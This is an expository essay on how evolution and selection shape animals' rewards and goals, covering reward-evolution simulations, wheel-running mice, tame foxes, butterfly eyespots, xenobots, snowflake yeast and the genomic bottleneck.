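An animal can sense much about its surroundings but very little about its expected number of offspring. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may turn some of this sensory information into signals that animals use to teach themselves. An inherited reward signal of this kind is an internal evaluation of events that steers what an agent learns during its life.

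Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let such evaluations evolve. Their agents lived in a simulated world where they could eat plants, shelter in trees and fall prey to carnivores. Each agent had two neural networks. An action network controlled its movements, and an evaluation network rated how good its current situation was. The agent became more likely to repeat a movement in similar situations if the rating rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. Genes fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting state of the action network. There was no fitness score, and agents reproduced if they survived and gathered enough energy.

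Ackley and Littman then compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one of these. Populations that could do both were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation. Learning alone did better than evolution alone, even though a learner with a bad evaluation network will learn the wrong things. Their explanation was that a good evaluation can be easier to specify than good behaviour. A few genes can make an agent evaluate being near a plant as good, whereas a complete set of instructions for reaching plants has to cover many different situations.

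Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out, and compared how quickly different genes changed. Early on, genes that made agents evaluate plants as good changed slowly, which suggests that selection was removing harmful mutations from them. Genes for approaching plants without learning changed more freely. Later this reversed, because most agents now approached plants from birth. A mutation that spoiled the evaluation then did little immediate harm, so the evaluations drifted. Ackley and Littman called this protection from selection "shielding".

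The reversal is the Baldwin effect with a drawback that could not arise in Hinton and Nowlan's model, because their organisms could never lose the ability to recognise success. It also shows that behaviour can be misleading evidence of an agent's evaluations. An agent that walks straight to a plant may have inherited that behaviour without inheriting a liking for plants, which would matter if the environment changed and the agent had to learn again. The result shows that evaluations can decay in this way, but it comes from one population in one artificial world, so it doesn't establish that they usually do.

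### Why the best reward need not be fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which inherited reward signal would serve fitness best. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. The reward function assigns a number to each state that the agent can be in. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function as

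r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent that lives and learns in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, E is the average over environments, and argmax picks out the reward function with the highest average. Fitness therefore judges the reward function, but the agent learns only from the reward.

#### Hunger and thirst

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by barriers. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between environments. Each step without hunger added one point of fitness, but a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step.

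Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The best one had these values:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 more reward when it was not thirsty, although drinking had no direct effect on fitness. Agents with this reward achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded only for not being hungry. But when the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, agents stayed near the water and did not eat enough.

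The fitness-based reward did worse because the agents were limited learners. They kept an estimate Q of how much reward each action would eventually bring and updated it after each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + 0.99 × best Q in the next state),

where α is the learning rate. If only eating brings a reward, the first successful meal raises the estimate for eating. A later visit raises the estimate for the step just before eating, and so on back along the route. The agent finds out that drinking is useful only after this information has travelled all the way from the food to the water. A small penalty for thirst makes the value of drinking apparent immediately. With unlimited experience, this learning method would eventually find the best behaviour for a reward based on fitness, but the agents had to eat while they were learning.

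*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes this benefit more generally: a well-chosen reward can make up for limited computation. An animal has even stronger reasons to use a stand-in for reproductive success, since it may never see its grandchildren and must decide whether to drink before it could know how many it will have.

In the last two rows of the table, the best reward function seems to make a full agent prefer being thirsty. Singh and colleagues ignored these states when measuring the effect of thirst because agents were in them so rarely. The difference in reward may therefore matter little to fitness, and it would be unwise to infer a preference for thirst from it.

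#### Opening boxes

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. An agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half open (−0.01) than in other hungry states (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, halfway through their lives. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn the connection between boxes and food after that point, at step 10,000. Someone watching the first half of an agent's life would have seen it repeatedly pursue an end that brought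 no benefit at the time.

In both experiments, Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list and picked the best one, rather than evolving a population. The experiments therefore show which of these rewards selection would favour if mutation produced them, but not that evolution would reach them. The researchers also chose what the rewards could depend on. A reward based on hunger and thirst works in every environment, while the agent has to learn where the water is. This split between what is inherited and what is learned is plausible for animals, but the experiments' design imposed part of it.

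### Rewards that change over generations

The best reward function changes when the environment or the learner changes. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what is good for the others. Evolution may improve the match between reward and fitness, but which behaviours increase fitness keeps changing, so there may be no final reward function.

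Abrantes and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their agents a fixed reward based on the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple environments, these agents survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. They could learn from a reward this close to fitness because the program tracked their genes and supplied the result, information that no animal has. Abrantes and colleagues also say that their reward, though aligned with fitness, may not be optimal, since a different one might be easier to learn from.

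van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, gave organisms an internal estimate of their own fitness and let it control their mutation rate. A high estimate lowered the rate and a low estimate raised it. In 100 simulated contests, such populations gradually drove rivals with fixed mutation rates towards extinction. Mutations were random in direction, but lineages moved away from poorly adapted types faster than from well-adapted ones.

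Another of van Hateren's simulations shows that this bias does not depend on fitness. One in four hereditary types had a low mutation rate, and the rest had a rate seven times higher. The population accumulated in the low-rate types because lineages left them more slowly, even though these types were no fitter. A population can therefore move towards a state that does not benefit it. Van Hateren argues that such a system would not last, because rivals using a better guide would outcompete it.

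Van Hateren concludes that the internal estimate is a genuine goal. By the working definition, a lineage that keeps returning to well-adapted types after the environment changes is goal-directed to some degree, but whether that makes the goal "genuine" is a philosophical question that the simulation cannot settle. Van Hateren expects selection to push the estimate as close to true fitness as an organism's physiology allows. The apparent conflict with Singh and colleagues' result arises because the two signals have different uses. An estimate that sets a mutation rate works best if it is accurate, while a reward is used to teach a limited learner what to do next.

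*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) describes a simulation of animals called Ents, in which the experimenter sets no fitness score or permanent task. The Ents live in a three-dimensional world, where they eat plants, spend energy on everything they do, find mates and die. Each Ent inherits a set of reward values from its mother, along with an expectation of how much of each reward it should receive. It learns throughout its life and passes on both, updated from its own experience.

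Bailey gave the Ents challenges that threatened their survival. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects. Nobody adjusted the rewards during the run. Survival and reproduction determined which reward values persisted, so the simulation is closer to an animal's situation than a search through a list of rewards is.

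But the Ents pass on changes acquired during life, which genes generally do not. The model therefore resembles a mixture of genetic and cultural inheritance, and is not evidence that natural selection on genes alone would adjust rewards so quickly. Bailey also wrote the updating rule and supplied a fixed set of actions, so the Ents can come to value new things but cannot invent a new kind of action. This limit is related to the way many open-ended simulations eventually stop producing anything new.

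### Behaviour that belongs to the whole system

In these simulations, an agent's goal is fairly easy to locate because its designers gave it a separate reward signal or evaluation network. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied evolved agents that had no such part. In the 1990s, he and John Gallagher used a genetic algorithm to evolve small neural networks that controlled the legs of a simulated insect. Fitness was the distance the insect walked. Each neuron followed the equation

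τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where yᵢ is the neuron's state, τᵢ sets how slowly it changes, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a bias, σ is an S-shaped function that limits each neuron's output, and Iᵢ is input from the senses. Evolution set the time constants, connections and biases, while the equation determined what the network did from moment to moment.

Beer analysed five-neuron controllers for a single leg. Some evolved with a sensor that reported the leg's angle, some without it, and some with it available only part of the time. All three groups produced good walkers. When Beer cut off the sensor, controllers that had evolved with constant access to it typically stopped walking, because the network settled into a steady state.

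With the sensor connected, the network's steady state changed as the leg moved. When the leg was forward, the network headed towards a state that put the foot down and pushed back. As the leg moved back, the sensor's signal changed, and the network headed towards a different state that lifted the foot and swung it forward. That movement changed the signal again, so the network never reached either state and the leg kept stepping. The rhythm was an attractor of the combined system of network, leg and ground, not of any one of them alone.

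Networks that evolved without the sensor produced a rhythm by themselves. Those that had the sensor only some of the time could also walk without it, but they used its signal to adjust their timing when they had it. All these insects needed a body and ground to walk, but the source of the rhythm differed between them, so it is too general to say that behaviour always belongs to brain, body and environment together.

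The controllers also show how selection can under-determine the mechanism it produces. Selection rewarded distance walked, and the resulting mechanisms performed similarly in their usual conditions but quite differently after losing one sensor. Beer had to manipulate the controllers to distinguish these mechanisms, because their fitness records did not show the difference.

In 2003 Beer analysed an agent with a more obvious goal. It had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving left and right beneath them. It had seven distance sensors and 14 neurons. The agent moved into line with an object, scanned it from side to side, and then either stayed beneath it or moved away. Because the scanning changed what the sensors detected, the agent helped produce the information it used. Beer swapped one shape for the other at different points in the fall and found that the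 agent became committed to catching or avoiding gradually, rather than at a single moment.

This agent reached the right end state from many starting positions, so it was goal-directed by the working definition, even though it had no separate component representing the goal of catching circles. Okasha, who prefers to define goals by an inner state that represents them, might deny that it had a goal. The method becomes difficult as networks grow. Beer could examine almost every feature of a five-neuron system, but nobody can do the same for an animal with millions of neurons, and a small network may not be typical of larger ones.

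### Programs that begin to copy themselves

All the agents so far started with the ability to reproduce, or with an algorithm that copied them. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues started with neither. They filled a simulated "soup" with about 131,000 random 64-byte programs, written in a language with ten instructions, and used no fitness function. At each step, the computer picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated them again. The instructions could move along the joined code and copy bytes from one place to another, so either program could rewrite itself or its partner.

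At first the programs did very little. In many runs, a program then appeared that copied itself over its partners, and its copies quickly took over the soup. This happened within 16,000 rounds of interaction in about 40 per cent of runs. The researchers included a low rate of random mutation, but replicators also arose without it, because the programs were altering one another.

The transition is a clear example of selection beginning in a system. Before it, interactions among the programs produced changes, but there were no lineages for selection to act on. Afterwards, the programs met Lewontin's conditions, and more efficient replicators displaced earlier ones. The programs now differed in fitness, although no one had written a formula for it.

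The designers arguably gave the programs much of what they needed to replicate. They put copying instructions in the language and let every program overwrite its partner. Real chemistry has no ready-made copying instruction, and the computer supplied the energy for every operation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested how much the language matters by trying a very simple one. Replicators are possible in that language but longer, and none arose in their runs.

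Other work also suggests that the language matters a great deal. In 2017 Christoph Adami and his colleagues tested every possible eight-instruction program in Avida, a system for digital evolution. Of about 209 billion programs, 914 could copy themselves, or roughly one in 230 million. The 2024 result came after Andrew Pargellis had reported spontaneous replicators in another system in the 1990s. Its main advance was to show that replicators could arise in several computing systems and that random mutation was not essential.

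The replicators' code leads to more copies of itself, but that alone does not make them goal-directed. A program that overwrites whatever lies beside it does not return to its course if something blocks it. To do so, it would need to detect obstacles and respond to them, as *E. coli* does when it tumbles. The simulation shows how selection can begin without a goal, but not how long selection would take to build a replicator that pursues one.

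## Laboratory experiments on living organisms

Experimenters can change the selection acting on living organisms by choosing which animals breed. They can also change the internal organisation without changing the genes, by taking cells out of an embryo and observing what the cells do elsewhere. Unlike programmers, they cannot write the rules of an agent's brain or body.

### Mice that want to run

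In 1993 the physiologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues bought 112 male and 112 female mice from a genetically varied laboratory stock. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes how they mated the mice at random for two generations, then divided the descendants into eight lines that never interbred. In four lines, picked at random, they bred from the mice that ran most on a wheel. In the other four, the controls, they ignored running when choosing parents.

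Researchers gave each young mouse a wheel for six days and counted only its running on the last two, partly because some mice are wary of a new object at first. In the selected lines, they mated the male and female that ran the most in each of ten families with mice from other families. Unlike the founders of the long-term *E. coli* experiment, the founding mice already differed genetically, so selection could act on those differences from the start.

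The number of lines matters because each one is small. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* puts the effective population size at about 35 per line, so gene variants can become common by chance. A difference between one selected line and one control line might therefore be due to chance, but if all four selected lines differ from all four controls, selection is a much better explanation.

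The selected mice came to run two and a half to three times as far per day as the controls, largely by running faster. Then the increase stopped, although the researchers went on selecting. In 2013 Vincent Careau and colleagues analysed 31 generations and nearly 18,000 mice, and found that the four selected lines had reached their limits at different times and different levels. These lines had lost some of their heritable variation, but not enough to explain the plateau. Litter sizes did not suggest that natural selection was acting against running, either. The genomes apparently kept changing after the behaviour had levelled off, since the signatures of selection that researchers detected later were very different, although chance could account for some of that difference in lines this small.

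#### Ability or motivation?

A mouse might run further because its body has improved or because it is keener to run. The selected mice did change physically. They have a higher aerobic capacity, and in two of the four lines a recessive gene variant that roughly halves the mass of the hind-leg muscles became common. The other two lines became high runners without the variant, so the same breeding rule produced different muscles, which is an example of under-determination in living animals.

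Selection also changed the mice's motivation in a way that nobody had planned. In 2007 Terry Belke and Garland made mice press a lever for a chance to run. When the reward was 90 seconds on the wheel, almost all the control mice earned the full 20 rewards in a session, but few of the selected mice did. When the reward was half an hour, almost all the mice in both groups earned all 20. The selected mice seem to have lost interest in short runs while remaining willing to work for long ones, rather than simply becoming more eager for a wheel. This makes sense because the researchers had selected mice by counting revolutions over two whole days.

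Justin Rhodes and colleagues also found evidence in the brain in 2003. They let selected and control mice run for six days, then blocked half of them from running on the seventh. Among the blocked mice, those from the selected lines had more activity in several brain regions, including the striatum, which receives dopamine and helps control motivation. Neither group was running at the time, so exertion cannot explain the difference. Frustration might explain it, but a mouse frustrated at losing its wheel presumably wanted to use it.

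Drug experiments support the same conclusion. Rhodes and Garland found that selected and control mice responded differently to Ritalin, which increases dopamine signalling, and to a drug that blocks D1-like dopamine receptors, but similarly to a drug that blocks D2-type receptors. The review *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior* reports that either stimulating or blocking D1-like receptors reduces wheel running in highly active mice but has no effect on inactive ones. These drugs can affect movement as well as motivation, so the drug experiments are weaker evidence than the lever-pressing.

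Some of the other brain evidence is even weaker. *Cerebellum Transcriptome of Mice Bred for High Voluntary Activity* examined gene activity related to movement and reward after 66 generations, but used only 16 males. They came from one selected line and one control line, so the study cannot separate the effects of selection from chance differences between the lines.

These mice are the closest living counterpart to Singh and colleagues' simulated agents, whose best reward was not the same as fitness. The researchers chose which mice bred based on their running. The mice could not know this, but selection changed their appetite for running. The change seems to have done little harm in the laboratory, since *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* found no reduction in lifespan or lifetime reproductive success when pairs stayed together and bred for a long time. However,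 laboratory mice have unlimited food, while a wild mouse with the same appetite for running would have to find the extra calories.

### Foxes that seek people

In 1959, in Siberia, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. Many domestic animals have floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, although people bred them for very different purposes. Belyaev suspected that all of them first had to become calm around humans, and that the other traits came along with tameness, as Dugatkin (2018) explains in *The silver fox domestication experiment*.

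His team started with 30 males and 100 females. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, they bred from about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation. Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. By generation 15, Dugatkin reports, the foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes.

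Selection seems to have worked partly by changing when foxes learn. In 1999 Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after his death, reported that unselected pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, and tame ones at nine weeks or later. The delay gives tame pups more time to get used to people. Genes that delay fear can therefore lead a fox to approach humans without specifying that behaviour, because the fox learns much of it from ordinary experience.

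#### How much came with tameness?

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) disputed the decades-old textbook claim that the foxes prove selection for one behaviour brings a whole set of bodily changes. The founding foxes' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s, although Dugatkin describes the founders as effectively wild. Photographs from the 1920s show people handling and feeding friendly foxes there, and the breeders deliberately selected for white markings. Some Canadian foxes had floppy ears as adults.

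Lord and colleagues also collected figures on how common the traits were in Belyaev's selected foxes and in the unselected ones:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears floppy beyond three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The famous floppy ears were extremely rare in both groups of foxes. The groups differed much more in white patches and curled tails, but Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamest foxes were the most likely to have these traits, as they should be if the same genes affect both tameness and appearance. In rats from another tameness experiment that Belyaev started, white spots and tameness were inherited separately. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so some of the curled tails may have been a sign of excitement.

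Lord and colleagues add that the fox populations were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences. This objection may be overstated, since the experimenters periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit such effects. But there was only one tame population to compare with the unselected one, and without replicate lines like those Garland's team had, it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to chance.

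*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 reply, accepts some points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics' criteria exclude changes that nearly all domestic animals share. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answer that even the evidence for smaller brains rests on poor comparisons. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. The cause of any shared traits is also unsettled. Dugatkin favours the idea that tameness reduces the number of neural crest cells, which migrate through the embryo and contribute to many tissues. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects this idea.

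The critique does not refute the behavioural result, but it makes the speed of the change less surprising, because selection was increasing a friendliness that some of the foxes already had. The foxes are, however, weak evidence that development links unrelated traits. A better test would apply selection to the link between the traits.

### Butterflies and the direct test of developmental bias

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots along its wings, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. If breeders select for a larger or blacker eyespot, the others on the wing change too. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) asked whether selection could change one eyespot without changing the others.

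The researchers studied two traits in pairs of eyespots, size and colour composition (how much of the eyespot is black rather than gold). In some lines they selected for the same change in both eyespots, such as two large ones, and in others for opposite changes, such as one large and one small. They kept two replicate lines for each combination, along with unselected controls. In most generations they bred from about 40 of the roughly 200 females they had measured.

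After ten generations of selecting both eyespots in the same direction, colour had shifted by 2 to 3 standard deviations and size by 4 to 6, well beyond anything in the starting population. Selecting them in opposite directions produced butterflies with new combinations of large and small eyespots, but none with one clearly black eyespot and one clearly gold. The rates of response below are the shift in a line's average divided by the total amount by which its chosen parents had differed from the average.

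| Selection on the two eyespots | Rates for size | Rates for colour composition |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.29–0.37 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Opposite directions | 0.20–0.44 | 0.00–0.04 |

This experiment tests developmental bias directly because selection was equally strong along and against the direction in which the eyespots normally vary. If selection alone determined the outcome, the experimenters should have obtained all four combinations of colour as readily as all four combinations of size.

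#### Where the bias comes from

During development, cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that weakens with distance. Surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong and gold where it is weaker. A stronger source makes a larger eyespot, and each eyespot has its own source, so sizes can evolve separately. Colour depends on the thresholds at which cells respond, and these thresholds seem to be the same across much of the wing.

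Allen and colleagues checked this by piercing the wings of pupae where no eyespot normally forms, which causes an extra eyespot to develop. The extra eyespot was more gold in lines selected for gold eyespots and more black in lines selected for black ones, so selection had changed how the surrounding tissue responds.

Lande's equation offers a way of judging how surprising the colour result is. If the two eyespots vary equally, the response to opposite selection, as a fraction of the response to selection in the same direction, should be

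[(1 − r_G) / (1 − r_P)] ÷ [(1 + r_G) / (1 + r_P)],

where r_G is the genetic correlation between the eyespots and r_P is the correlation in their visible form. For size, r_G was 0.58 and r_P was 0.52, which gives 0.84. The actual fraction, averaged over the lines, was about 0.96. For colour, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.42, which gives 0.47, but the actual fraction was only about 0.17.

The discrepancy does not refute Lande's equation, because the estimated genetic correlation for colour is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.15. A true value of about 0.87 would account for the result, and the developmental explanation suggests why it could be that high. If the whole wing shares its thresholds, most of the visible colour difference between two eyespots will come from accidents of growth that offspring do not inherit. Development would then explain the values in the matrix G, which cannot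 be explained by the equation alone.

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that past natural selection may instead have acted differently on the two traits, or that the stock may by chance have lacked the rare gene variants that would separate the colours.

Related species help with this, because such variants have had far longer to arise in them. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies. In most groups the colours of the two main forewing eyespots were tightly correlated, as we would expect from the bias. They were not tightly correlated in the genus *Heteropsis*, from Madagascar, where many species have a much wider yellow ring on the rear eyespot.

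The researchers then moved signalling cells from the rear eyespot to other parts of the wing in 473 pupae of one *Heteropsis* species. The same cells produced a narrow yellow ring towards the front of the wing and a broad one further back, with a sharp boundary near one vein. The signal had stayed the same, but the rear tissue had evolved its own response to it. After this change, eyespots in the genus diversified quickly. So the bias withstood ten generations of strong selection and seems to have held in most of these butterflies throughout their history, but a change in development can remove it.

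### Xenobots

Butterfly development limits what selection can reach. Frog cells offer the opposite case, in which development produces something that nobody selected frogs to do.

In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design small moving bodies. The computer assembled simulated bodies from passive blocks, which represented skin, and contracting blocks, which represented heart muscle. It scored each body on how well it performed a task such as moving across a surface. All the selection on these shapes took place in the computer. The researchers then built some of the best designs by hand from the cells of frog embryos and called them xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

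The following year the group showed that the cells can move without muscle or a designed shape. Skin cells from an early embryo, left together in a dish, form a ball, grow beating hairs called cilia, and swim. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* stresses that their genes are unmodified. In a tadpole, these cells would sit on the surface of the body, where their cilia would move mucus.

Also in 2021, the researchers put xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the cells into piles. The cells stuck together, and the larger piles developed over several days into new swimming xenobots, which could gather cells in turn. Ball-shaped xenobots kept this up for at most two rounds. An evolutionary algorithm then suggested a C shape, and xenobots that the researchers cut into this shape started a series of up to four rounds.

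#### Goals or side effects?

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes xenobots as exploring their environment autonomously, and argues that evolution gave frog cells a much wider range of abilities than they need to build frogs. *Mind the matter* describes xenobots as "foraging". *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* is more careful, and treats how much xenobots sense, decide or learn as a question for experiments.

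The mechanical explanation is simpler. A body that swims among loose, sticky cells will push some of them together, and a C-shaped body gathers more because it acts as a scoop. The xenobot does not need to detect the cells for this to happen. Xenobots would provide better evidence of a goal if they turned towards loose cells, went round a barrier to reach them, or went back to a pile after an experimenter had scattered it. Until someone shows this, gathering cells is better described as a side effect of swimming.

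Swimming comes a little closer to meeting the working definition, since cells from many different embryos end up as similar moving bodies. That makes the body an attractor of development, although not necessarily a goal of the body once it exists. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports that windpipe cells from adult human donors also built themselves into moving bodies, without genetic changes, after decades as part of a flat lining. But the windpipe is another tissue whose cilia move mucus, so evolution had already supplied the means of movement in both cases.

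### Snowflake yeast and new bearers of goals

A xenobot can be copied only while somebody keeps supplying loose frog cells, so selection among xenobots cannot get very far. Watson points out that explaining an organism's parts by how they help it survive assumes that the organism is already a unit with its own fitness. But an organism's cells descend from ancestors that mostly lived alone. Experiments on brewer's yeast show how a group of cells can become a unit that selection acts on.

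In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues let yeast settle in a tube each day and started the next day's culture from whatever had reached the bottom. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured clumps. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* cautions that the procedure does not mimic any particular selection pressure in nature, though predators that cannot swallow large prey might have a similar effect.

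Clumps of yeast can appear within a week. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces them to a single mutation that disables the gene ACE2, so that daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. As the cells keep budding, the cluster grows into a branching shape like a snowflake. The crowded cells press against one another until a connection snaps and a branch breaks off to start a new cluster. This way of reproducing follows from the geometry of the branches rather than from selection for it.

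The same geometry also means that the cells in a new cluster are usually genetically identical, because every cell in the broken branch descends from the cell at its base. A mutation that arises in one cell soon ends up in clusters where every cell carries it, so selection can act on differences between clusters with the mutation and clusters without it. There is also little conflict within a cluster, because its cells have no genetically different competitors there.

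Selection for fast settling repeatedly produces multicellular clusters in yeast. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes ten populations of a dairy yeast whose ancestors separated from those of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. The researchers let each culture settle for seven minutes a day and kept the bottom 6.7 per cent. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within about 70 generations, though some single cells persisted alongside them. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution* reports ACE2 mutations in every lineage.

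Large size took much longer to evolve. Over 400 to 600 daily transfers, some clusters became visible to the naked eye. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that they ended up 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestor, and lists three changes that made this possible. The cells packed less densely, which reduced the pressure between them. The connections between mother and daughter cells became larger and stronger. The branches also grew around one another and became entangled, so splitting a cluster required breaking many connections instead of one. Selection favoured larger clusters, and the physics of crowded branches determined which mutations could produce them.

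*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* also compares snowflake yeast with yeast that forms clumps when separate cells stick together. The clumping yeast reached a large size much more easily, by becoming stickier. But its clumps can mix cells of different ancestry, so selection on the clump has less influence on what happens inside it. Clumping may therefore be a poor way to evolve a complicated body.

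A snowflake cluster has no goals that its cells lack, and it sinks only because it is heavy. But it grows, reproduces and passes on features that belong to the group, such as its size and toughness. If a later mutation made the cells signal to one another so that the cluster moved towards food, selection could favour clusters that did this. A group could therefore come to have its own goals by first reproducing as a group and later steering as one. So far, the experiments have produced only group reproduction.

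### Why no experiment isolates self-organisation

The mouse and fox experiments show that selection can change what an animal seeks within tens of generations by altering reward and fear. The animal does not need to represent the breeder's criterion. The butterfly experiments show that equally strong selection can succeed or fail depending on how development works. Experiments with xenobots and snowflake yeast show that cells can produce a new form of movement or reproduction before any selection for it.

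In all of these experiments, self-organisation acts on cells already shaped by selection. Frog skin cells can build a swimming body because their ancestors evolved cilia and proteins that hold cells together through selection. Yeast cells branch as they do because they already reproduced by budding. Buckley and colleagues could start with springs that had no history of selection, but biologists cannot obtain cells without such a history.

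Breeding experiments have the reverse problem. Garland's team could compare selected with unselected mice, but could not compare the effects of the same selection on mice with and without a working reward system. The butterfly experiment comes closest to this second comparison, because it applied similar selection to size and colour, which develop differently in the same species. But these traits may also differ in other ways.

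A few species of *Heteropsis* seem to have kept the old bias. Brattström and colleagues suggest a cleaner comparison, in which researchers would put these species, and relatives that have lost the bias, through the same selection as *B. anynana*. The trait and the selection would be the same, and development would be the main difference. An equivalent experiment on goals would select for running in two groups of mice whose reward circuits responded differently to the wheel from the start, and test whether they came to want the same thing.

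## What animals and people pursue, compared with reproductive success

Garland's team bred from the mice that ran furthest, and their descendants came to want long runs, although they didn't know they were being bred for distance. Natural selection has shaped wild animals and people in much the same way. Their ancestors out-reproduced others, but they inherited bodies and brains that lead them to pursue food, warmth, company and sex, which usually but not always results in offspring. Some writers on AI think this gap between what people pursue and what selection favoured is a warning about trained software, and others think it is irrelevant.

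### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by rough estimates, 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list giving the target of every synapse would therefore need

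10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the human genome, so the real gap is probably wider. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019.

The comparison proves that the genome doesn't list each connection separately, but the genome could still determine them all, because a short rule can fix any number of connections, just as a short command can print a long string. The comparison also doesn't show that animals have to learn their behaviour. In 2013 Jesse Weber, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues crossed two closely related species of mouse, one that digs a long burrow with an escape tunnel and one that digs a short burrow without one. A few regions of the genome accounted for much of the difference in tunnel length,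 and a single region affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel. Small inherited differences can evidently change a complicated behaviour if most of what produces it is already in place.

Lack of room in the genome is not the only reason animals learn. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. It learns, for example, to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill, although a list of its wiring would take only roughly 58,000 bits and its genome holds about 200 million.

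The AI researcher Alexander Turner raised a different difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Genes can build a sugar detector on the tongue and connect it to the brain's reward system, because the tongue is in the same place in everyone. But a concept such as "my grandchildren" forms through experience, in connections whose positions the genome does not determine. Even a genome with unlimited capacity could not specify which neurons to connect to the reward system. Turner concludes that genes cannot directly make people care about anything they have to learn to recognise.

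The argument is weaker where brains store what they learn in predictable places. For example, a region that responds strongly to faces develops in roughly the same part of most people's brains. Genes can also influence learned concepts indirectly, by steering what an animal pays attention to while it learns.

### How a chick comes to follow its mother

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but it has never seen her. It learns what to follow by filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching. Konrad Lorenz made this famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him instead of a goose. In a typical laboratory experiment, researchers hatch chicks in darkness, show each one a moving red box, and later let it choose between the box and something unfamiliar. The chick usually goes to the box.

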